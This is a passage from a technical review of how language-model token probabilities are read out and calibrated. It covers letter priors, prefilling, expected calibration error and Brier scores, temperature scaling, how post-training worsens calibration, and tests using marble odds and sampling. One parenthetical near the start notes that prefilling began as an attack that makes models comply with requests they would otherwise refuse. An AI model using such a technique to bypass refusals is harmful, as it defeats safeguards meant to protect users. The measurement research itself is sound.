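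Adding an instruction to the prompt worked nearly as well as prefilling for Gemma 2 on MMLU, with 70.2% accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of several other models. Prefilling was more dependable, though it also lowered accuracy occasionally. On a test of moral decisions, it reduced Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Prefilling changes the question that the probabilities answer. They now show which letter the model would write if it had already committed itself to giving one. That suits a test of knowledge. It suits an opinion survey less well, because a model that would have refused must now choose. (The technique began as an attack that makes models comply with requests they would otherwise decline.)

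### Which tokens count as a letter

A letter's probability may be split between several tokens, such as "D" with and without a space before it. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of these variants and reports the total for all the permitted answers. Adding up variants can change the answer. If two variants of one option have probabilities of 0.25 each and another option has a single variant at 0.40, the first option wins with 0.50, but a model that writes its most probable token would give the second.

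If only one variant is used, the choice can also affect the results. *Mind the Gap* compares the two spacing conventions. Including the space in the letter's token improved Qwen 2.5 72B by over 11% on HellaSwag and moved it ahead of the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. With digits as labels, the two conventions gave identical results for Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer always splits the space from the digit. The paper measures accuracy and calibration but not which letters the models chose, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from a different letter prior.

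A separate space token can also make a readout meaningless. Guo and colleagues put a space before each of the five ratings used in G-Eval, a method for scoring summaries. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the probability on the ratings' first tokens from almost nothing to 0.994. But all five ratings now began with the same space token, so every summary got the same score.

The clearest effect on a letter prior comes from a medical test in two languages. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, gave 4,927 Arabic and 2,816 English examination questions to Qwen2.5-7B and to Jais, a 7-billion-parameter model adapted for Arabic. The options had Latin letters in both languages, but on the Arabic questions Jais often answered with the corresponding Arabic letter. Mariya therefore scored its Arabic answers in two ways, once with the Latin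 letters alone and once with the probabilities of both scripts added together:

| Letters counted | Letter mass | Share of answers that are C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin only | 0.476 | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| Latin and Arabic | 0.926 | 59.6% | 30.8% |

C was correct for 23.7% of the questions. Jais seems to prefer C mildly when only Latin letters are counted, and very strongly when both scripts are counted. The measurement with both scripts is closer to what the model would write, because the Latin letters alone leave out about half of the probability. A correction fitted to the Latin letters would miss most of the preference.

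Counting letters in both scripts gave almost the same accuracy as counting only Latin letters, but it changed the answer on 1,746 questions, or 35.4%. Of these, 439 were right only with both scripts and 385 only with Latin letters. The other 922 changed from one wrong option to another. On the English questions, the Arabic letters had almost no probability, and the choice of script changed no answers. Jais still chose C on 49.0% of the English questions, so script alone does not explain its preference for C.

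The end of the prompt also affected the total probability on the answer letters. Mariya tested three endings on Qwen with 50 English questions. The letters received practically all of the probability with two endings and only 0.263 with the third. An earlier ending, which had a stray space after the words that ask for the answer, had given 0.888.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and the first token of such a reply gives little information about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the post-trained Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. Forcing the reply to start with one of the less likely tokens left the share of correct solutions almost unchanged, but in the base model, less likely openings led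 to fewer correct solutions.

Reading the letter at the end of the reasoning avoids this problem but creates another. The letter's probability then depends on the particular reasoning that the model happened to write. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a possible chain of reasoning and $\ell$ a letter, the model's overall probability of answering $\ell$ is

$$p(\ell \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\ell \mid x, r),$$

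where the sum runs over everything the model might write before the letter. The probability at the end of one reply is a single $p(\ell \mid x, r)$.

Suppose 60% of a model's chains of reasoning lead to B and 40% lead to C, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever letter it reached. Any one reply will show near certainty in B or C, even though the overall probability of B is only about 0.60. The final letter mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to that letter, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

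In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) observed this in math problems with numerical answers. On GSMHard, a more difficult version of GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 81.0% correctly after reasoning. The average gap between the probability of the answer tokens and accuracy was 19.0 points, so the average probability must have been practically 100%. The wrong answers must therefore have had probabilities near 100% too.

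The reasoning contains more information than the answer tokens about whether the answer is right. Ma and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over the whole reply, and this average matched accuracy better than the answer tokens' probabilities did in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Part of that improvement may come simply from including less certain tokens, which lowers a confidence that was too high. Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where the running average tended to rise in replies that ended correctly and fall in those that ended wrongly. The differences at individual tokens were small and became clear only when added up over the reply.

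Reasoning also limits what prior correction can do. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99 after reasoning, dividing out a prior that favours A by two to one lowers it only to 0.98. A preference for A or for the first option could still affect which option the model reasons its way to, but the division can't remove that effect because it is already in the text before the model writes the letter. But details of the readout matter less after step-by-step reasoning. The spacing convention then changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU by only half a point, from 69.6% to 70.1%.

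### What commercial interfaces return in 2026

Anthropic still provides no token probabilities for its models. Its *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide in Chinese to using OpenAI's software library with Claude, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, says that support for individual settings depends on the model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) reports that log-probabilities were unavailable for most models in the GPT-5 and o series, but available for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

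*JEV versus LLMs* reports that interfaces that return log-probabilities usually give only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI returns at most five, and none if the model reasons before answering. On a nine-point rating scale, at least four ratings are therefore returned without a probability. Jev gives every option a probability, but rounds it to two decimals.

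An answer letter missing from the returned tokens has a small probability, but its exact value can matter. Suppose the five tokens returned are "A" at 0.90, "B" at 0.06, "A" with a space at 0.02, "The" at 0.01 and "C" at 0.004. D can have at most 0.004, because otherwise it would have displaced C. That bound is enough to choose the answer to this one question, but not to average logarithms over four rotations. If D's true probability is one in a hundred million, using 0.004 for it in one rotation makes that option's geometric mean 25 times too large.

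Counting the answers in repeated replies, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo, doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it is imprecise. With 100 replies, the estimated share for an option that the model chooses half of the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For a model that reasons before it answers, though, counting estimates the overall probability of each option, because each reply contains new reasoning, whereas the probability of the final letter in a single reply depends on the reasoning in that reply.

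## Whether the probabilities match the rate of being right

Researchers can check a model's confidence against an answer key, whether they get the confidence from logits or from counting repeated replies. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of its answers on 1,000 questions and only 600 are right, its confidence was too high.

### Measuring the gap

Let $\hat{p}$ be the probability of the answer that the model chooses. The model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value $c$ that occurs,

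$$\Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \hat{p} = c) = c.$$

Few answers have exactly the same probability, so researchers group answers with similar ones into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

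Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The average confidence is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.71. The difference is only 0.08 because the model's underconfidence in the last group partly offsets its overconfidence in the others.

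Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out a weakness of the measure. A model can bring its ECE close to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. In the example, a confidence of 0.71 for all 100 answers would do it, although that number says nothing about which answers to trust. The *Brier score* doesn't reward this trick as much. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

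$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The model in the table scores 0.206, the same as stating a confidence of 0.71 for every answer. Correcting the model's confidences to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 for the three groups lowers the score to 0.193. The constant and the corrected confidences both have an ECE of zero, but only the corrected ones separate good answers from doubtful ones.

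ECE also depends on choices that researchers don't always justify, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers. Some researchers count only the chosen letter, while others count all four letters as separate predictions. A model that is always certain and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40 by the first method and 0.20 by the second. The second figure is lower because the model gives the other three letters zero probability, and they are usually wrong.

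### Calibrated without knowing anything

A model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 regardless of the question always chooses A. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it is right 25% of the time with a confidence of 40%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

If the answer key happens to be 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, the same model is perfectly calibrated, both on its chosen answer and on every other letter. Its probabilities still carry no information about any particular question, and the Brier score doesn't reveal this either. Averaged over all four letters, the model scores 0.175, which is better than the 0.1875 of a model that gives every letter 0.25, because its probabilities match the letter frequencies in the key.

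Good calibration on a benchmark therefore doesn't imply knowledge or rule out a letter prior. Rotating the options would reveal the prior in this case, because it would even out the answer key and the 15-point gap would return.

ECE can also miss a letter prior in a model that often answers correctly. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.70 and chooses A and D equally often. Its A answers are right 60% of the time and its D answers 80%, as one would expect if it defaults to A when uncertain. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. *Class-wise* ECE, which calculates the error separately for each letter, gives a gap of 10 percentage points for both.

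Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran a check of this kind on Anthropic's models of the time in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They replaced option D in MMLU with "none of the above" and measured calibration on D alone. Calibration became much worse, and accuracy fell too. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, seemed strongly biased against the new option, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. This bias is against a wording rather than a letter, but a single figure for the whole benchmark would have obscured it in the same way.

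### What a temperature can and can't fix

The usual remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

$$q_T(\ell \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_\ell / T)}{\sum_{m \in L} \exp(z_m / T)}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the right answers in a labelled sample, then use it on new questions.

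Temperature scaling can't remove a letter preference at any finite temperature. It changes the ratio between two letters' probabilities from $q(A)/q(B)$ to $(q(A)/q(B))^{1/T}$, and a ratio above one stays above one. At a temperature of 2, Phi-3-mini's 0.56 for A against 0.44 for heat becomes 0.53 against 0.47, and the answer is still wrong. For the know-nothing model, the best temperature on a balanced key is infinite, because each letter gets 0.25 only at that setting. An infinite temperature would also erase all the information in a better model's probabilities.

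A correction with a separate term for each letter can do what a temperature can't:

$$q(\ell \mid x) \propto \exp(z_\ell / T + b_\ell).$$

With $T = 1$ and $b_\ell$ equal to minus the logarithm of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the know-nothing model gives every letter exactly 0.25. This is the same as dividing out a prior. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, accordingly describes contextual calibration as a case of *vector scaling*, a more general method that also gives each class its own multiplier. *probly* (2026) notes that vector scaling can correct class-specific errors that a single temperature misses. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) had already found that temperature scaling often left classifiers with systematically biased class probabilities, and it used the formula above to correct them.

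The methods estimate $b_\ell$ differently. Contextual calibration uses an empty input and PriDe uses rotations of the options, so neither needs an answer key. If $b_\ell$ is instead fitted to labelled questions, it also reflects how often each letter is correct in the key. If 40% of the sample's right answers are A, the fitted term will favour A, so the sample needs a balanced key or shuffled options.

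Removing a model's prior for certain answer letters does little to reduce overconfidence. In Zheng and colleagues' test on MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo's average top probability was about 19 points above its accuracy, and PriDe, which removes the letter prior, left almost all of that gap.

The fitted temperature has a further weakness, which is that it may not suit other questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the ECE of four post-trained models on a mixture of MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests. One temperature came from questions of the same kind and the other from an out-of-domain setting built on Alpaca, a general dataset of questions and replies:

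| Model | No correction | Temperature from other data | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The method works very well with similar questions, but the borrowed temperature made two of the models worse. It did help OLMo 2, where the error on the chosen answer fell by nearly half, but the class-wise error only fell from 0.090 to 0.081. We would expect this if part of the error is specific to letters, though Jin and colleagues did not reorder the options to find out.

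Their own method retrains the model together with separate scales and shifts for each token. On Mistral it reached an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.314 for a version with a single temperature. I think this is weak evidence about letters, because the method also changed the model's weights, it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 points, and its results varied between runs.

Adjusting the temperature cannot separate answers that have the same confidence, which limits its use on some commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

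### Before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that letter probabilities can be well calibrated. They tested base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench and several harder sets. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It also depended on the format, and good calibration required showing the model the lettered options before it answered. A version of the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

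OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same contrast in a much stronger model. On part of MMLU, the base version's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right, and post-training significantly worsened the match. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine later model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

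The most careful recent comparison therefore uses open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt of the base model and once in the chat format, which marks the turns of user and assistant. This separates the effect of the training from the effect of the format:

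| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
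| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The models' probabilities therefore matched their accuracy less closely, even though accuracy rose in every pair.

The paper describes calculating the scores over all four answer letters, but the published figures fit a calculation that uses only the chosen letter. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B has an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.42 each. A model that is right 58.1% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 100% would get 0.42 on both measures if only the chosen letter is used, and 0.21 if all four are. Gemma 3 4B must therefore have given its choice a probability close to 100% on nearly every question.

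If a model gave every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy $a$, its Brier score would be $a(1-a)$, where lower is better. All six base models beat this benchmark. In the chat format, four of the six post-trained models did worse than it when their probabilities were taken at face value. One of them, Qwen3 4B, scored 0.246, while a constant confidence of 73%, its accuracy, would have scored 0.197.

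Post-training harms calibration more on harder questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The ECE of Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.04 to 0.48 after post-training, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 49.4% to 47.8%. The ECE of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.06 to 0.45, again with almost no change in accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%. A model that is nearly always certain has an ECE close to its error rate, which explains why ECE is so much higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

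Some post-trained models lose less than this, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which lost only about five points in the 2026 comparison. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that the letter probabilities were highly calibrated for most of the models it tested, but "actively anti-calibrated" for the post-trained versions of two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

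### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to judge an answer that was already in the conversation. They put each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or the user's message, then asked whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability the model assigned to "true". They also had the model state its confidence, as a percentage or in words from "very low" to "very high".

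All six models had more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own. On average, the probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher, the stated percentage 18.1 points and the verbal rating 26.8 points. Calibration was also generally worse, with an ECE 0.098 higher for the probability of "true". GPT-5.2 showed a smaller effect, with a probability of "true" 7.6 points higher. The researchers call this an *ownership bias* and recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence.

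The name suggests more than the experiment can show. The experiment went through all four options, so most of the answers in the assistant's message were ones the model would not have chosen. The label, or something that came with it, raised the confidence. In the percentage version, the question also changed from "the answer" to "your answer". The four confidences for one question added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Coherent probabilities would add up to 100% in both cases.

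The effect also can't directly explain the overconfident letter probabilities in the table, because they are read at the first token, before the conversation contains any answer from the model.

### Why base models come out calibrated

Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on the training objective. Pretraining minimises the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. With two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Correcting any miscalibration reduces the loss in the same way, so training should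 already have made the correction if it is easy to learn.

In the theory, "an improvement of this kind" means multiplying the probability of the model's leading answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence in that answer, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. (A factor of 0.64 turns 70% into 60%.) Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its leading answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused, and argue that the adjustment is easy when the model can compute, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. For these two steps, they prove only weaker statements.

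With lettered options, the last condition is easy to meet because the answer is a single token whose probability the model computes directly. The theory also covers free-form answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same. The test of this *semantic calibration* used 50 replies per question. Another language model grouped replies with the same meaning where necessary, and the share of replies in the largest group was the confidence.

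More than 650 experiments tested three predictions on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a word or a sentence, and even at a billion parameters or fewer.
2. Training with an objective other than log loss can break calibration. Many post-trained models were indeed miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version trained on example replies stayed fairly well calibrated. The version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, did not.
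3. Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because the model can't know its final answer before it has worked it out. On the mathematics problems, base models that reasoned were *under*confident. The most common answer was almost always right on the school problems, but it often had only a modest share of the 50 replies.

A further experiment tested the proposed cause more directly. Small LoRA adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models were trained to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter learned this well and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was mostly on problems that the model solved by reasoning. With only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one dataset, the result is little more than a correlation in the expected direction.

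The theory applies to questions resembling the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it could fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues had found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the options were lettered, possibly because the prompt then included the true answer.

The argument also raises a question about letter bias. If a base model gives A too much probability on average, lowering A's logit by a constant would reduce the loss, and this should be very easy to learn. Yet base models such as Llama 30B had clear letter preferences. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns confidence in the leading answer, not which letter leads. A model like the one that was right 60% of the time at A and 80% at D satisfies it perfectly. Alternatively, the preference may have been correct for the training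 data, where the answer keys may be uneven, and an error only on a balanced benchmark. These models would then resemble the know-nothing model on its favourable key. But uneven keys alone can't explain why models of different sizes trained on the same data prefer different letters.

### Explanations for the damage

The second prediction is that the training objective causes the miscalibration, and a small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model's evidence gives B a 60% chance of being right and C a 40% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time yields an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always answering B yields 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of B toward 100%, while log loss would have kept it at 60%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports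 this drift in Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with rewards for correct results. The average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several replies to the same question, produced overconfident predictions. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones, and so did GRPO without the step that divides rewards by their spread within each group of replies. Part of the damage may therefore come from that step. These models had to predict probabilities, though, whereas most post-training rewards a single right or preferred answer.

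Preference training may also cause miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work which found that the reward models used in this training favour confident replies whether or not they are right. They also cite work that attributes miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that may be correct.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) argues that training on example replies can also significantly worsen calibration, because it makes the network's internal features less diverse. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, since such training uses log loss and should therefore be harmless. In the paper's tests, *label smoothing*, which gives the wrong tokens a small share of the target probability during training, reduced the error for every combination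 of model and dataset. The disagreement with the theory may be smaller than it looks, because log loss favours calibration on the data the model trains on, and multiple-choice tests rarely resemble chat replies.

Post-trained models seem to be overconfident even after accounting for how they begin a reply. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) separates uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format, such as whether to start with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". A preference about format can distort raw probabilities, but the paper found that post-trained models were still overconfident when they began with a choice. The 2026 comparison also suggests this, since most of the increase in ECE appears in the plain-prompt column, without the chat format.

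If post-training mostly sharpened well-calibrated probabilities, a single temperature should restore their calibration. The value of 2.5 that worked on three tests in 2022 supports this view, while the failure of borrowed temperatures in 2026 is evidence against it. Hu and colleagues recovered some of the lost calibration by blending the weights of the base and post-trained models. On GPQA, a blend with 70% of the weight on post-trained Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model, and was more accurate than either original model. Another workaround is to ask a post-trained model to state its confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found this stated confidence better calibrated than GPT-4's token probabilities.

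### One order of the options

No study that compares base and post-trained models on lettered questions describes rotating the options, including Kadavath and colleagues, the GPT-4 report, the comparison of six model pairs on MMLU and the MMLU-Pro results. The calibration errors in these studies therefore combine misplaced confidence in the content with any effect of the letter prior. This does not apply to Nakkiran and colleagues, who used free answers.

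A preference for one letter could account for much of a model's calibration error. If a post-trained model knew half of the answers on a ten-option test and put nearly all its probability on A whenever it didn't know, its ECE would be about 0.45, close to that of Gemma 3 27B, and all of the error would come from the letter preference. The published figures don't rule this out, but rotating the options would, because the answer the model is certain of would then move to a different option each time.

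Khan and colleagues found that averaging over four rotations narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in two small Qwen3 models, from about 24 points to 9 in the larger model and from about 19 points to 3 in the smaller one. Part of this improvement comes from averaging itself, which flattens the probabilities whether or not the model has a letter prior. That flattening helps an overconfident model but could make a well-calibrated base model underconfident.

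Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model's answers to one phrasing of a question may not reflect its uncertainty about the meaning, so they average over paraphrases. They report better "calibration", but measure it with the AUC, which shows only whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

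## Questions whose correct probability is known

A factual question has a right answer but no right probability, and a model's errors on it reflect both its preferences and gaps in its knowledge. Questions about chance avoid both problems. If a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles and someone takes one without looking, the chance of red is 99/197, or 50.3%. The prompt contains everything needed to work this out, so if a model gives red a very different probability, the difference must come from its preferences or the way it treats the request, not from missing knowledge.

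### The marble test

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, built 165,000 questions of this kind. They combined five short stories about marbles, shirts, paint and sports bibs with 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours. Each story breaks off just before the colour that someone picked. The software then reads the probabilities of the two colours as the next word, adding up variants with capitals and leading spaces. The prompts for the 12 post-trained models explicitly asked for words with probabilities that match the numbers in the text. (The paper calls such a match "calibration", but it compares probabilities with stated odds, not with a rate of right answers.)

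For a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o assigned red a probability of 99.7%, a lead of 5.8 logits. The correct lead is 0.01 logits.

To score all the questions, they used the *Wasserstein distance*. In general, this is the least amount of probability that one has to move, multiplied by how far it has to travel, to turn one distribution into another. For a single question with two colours, the published scores equal the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2$ and the correct ones $p_1, p_2$:

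$$d = \sqrt{(\pi_1 - p_1)^2 + (\pi_2 - p_2)^2}.$$

If the model's two probabilities sum to one, both differences have the same size, and $d$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the gap for either colour. GPT-4o's gap of 49 percentage points on the red marble gives a score of 0.70. These are average scores for some of the models and for several simple strategies, where lower is better:

| Model or strategy | Average distance |
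|---|---|
| *70% on the more numerous colour* | 0.15 |
| *Random probabilities* | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 |
| *Everything on the more numerous colour* | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.55 |
| *Everything on the first colour* | 0.71 |

Ten of the 12 models scored between 0.40 and 0.51, and all of them did worse than random probabilities. The random strategy draws two numbers between 0 and 1 and applies a softmax, so each colour gets between 27% and 73%. Any strategy near the middle does well here, because the more numerous colour had a chance of about 67% on average. Always answering 50% would score about 0.24, while a random strategy that puts nearly everything on one colour scores 0.71. The comparison therefore shows that the models' probabilities are far too concentrated, but not that they are unrelated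 to the number of each colour.

Some of the error also comes from probability given to answers other than the two colours, rather than from misjudging the odds. Yi 1.5 34B gave the two colours a combined probability of only 62%, and the missing 38% adds to its error because the probabilities are not rescaled to sum to 100%.

### Effects of order and colour

GPT-4o-mini's answers depended on the order in which the story named the colours. When purple came before white, the model put nearly all its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, it chose the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 cases. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, it gave purple 99.8%, although the correct probability is 34%. GPT-4o gave purple 24.5% on the same question, which is fairly close.

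Neither a preference for the first colour listed nor one for purple explains this pattern alone. If GPT-4o-mini always favoured the first colour, it would have favoured white in the second case, and if it always favoured purple, the numbers wouldn't have mattered there. Order and colour both affected other models too, but in different ways.

Lovering and colleagues suspect that the frequency of the numbers in the training data also matters. On the colour questions, when the two numbers differed greatly in frequency, the base models tended to score worse and the OpenAI models better. Lopsided odds may be a simpler explanation. Small numbers tend to be more common in text than large ones, so two numbers that differ greatly in frequency often give lopsided odds. A model that puts all its probability on the larger number scores better when the odds are lopsided, while one that stays near 50%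 scores worse, which would produce both correlations without any effect of frequency.

Kensho later repeated the test with 10,000 new questions per model. GPT-5.2 always chose the larger number, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the first item. None of the models matched the odds, and GPT-4o still had the lowest average error. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, so their results may not apply to normal use. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports a similar mismatch on ten prompts about dice and other chance events. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat always named a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones.

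Harder versions of the test are less clear than the marble questions, where the counts in the prompt determine the correct probability. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) computed exact probabilities for the outputs of small computer programs and compared them with models' predictions. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the exact probabilities. However, the prompts did not specify how the programs were weighted, so a model could differ from the reference simply because it weighted them differently.

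### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that puts 99.7% on red might still be able to state the odds correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared describing a distribution with sampling from it in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they asked GPT-4o 200 separate times to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A every time. Told to give 1 half of the time, 5 half of the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always gave 1. It followed the rule against 2, 3 and 4, which a single answer can satisfy, but not the even split between 1 and 5.

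The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For two options, it equals the difference between the two probabilities of either option. Over five target distributions, GPT-4o's single answers had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target. When the model instead wrote a list of 20 draws or stated the probabilities directly, the distance was 0.03.

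The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. The items in the list of 20 also came in nearly the same order each time, so they were not random draws, and a "list" of one item failed just as single answers did.

Opinion surveys are a better test of whether a model can describe a distribution, because the prompt doesn't contain it. When GPT-4o directly estimated how the public had answered 100 survey questions, its estimates were an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it instead answered as 100 simulated respondents and the replies were counted, the average distance was 0.46. The model evidently had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers didn't reproduce.

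Jang and colleagues also measured single answers at successive stages of training:

| Model | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.203 |
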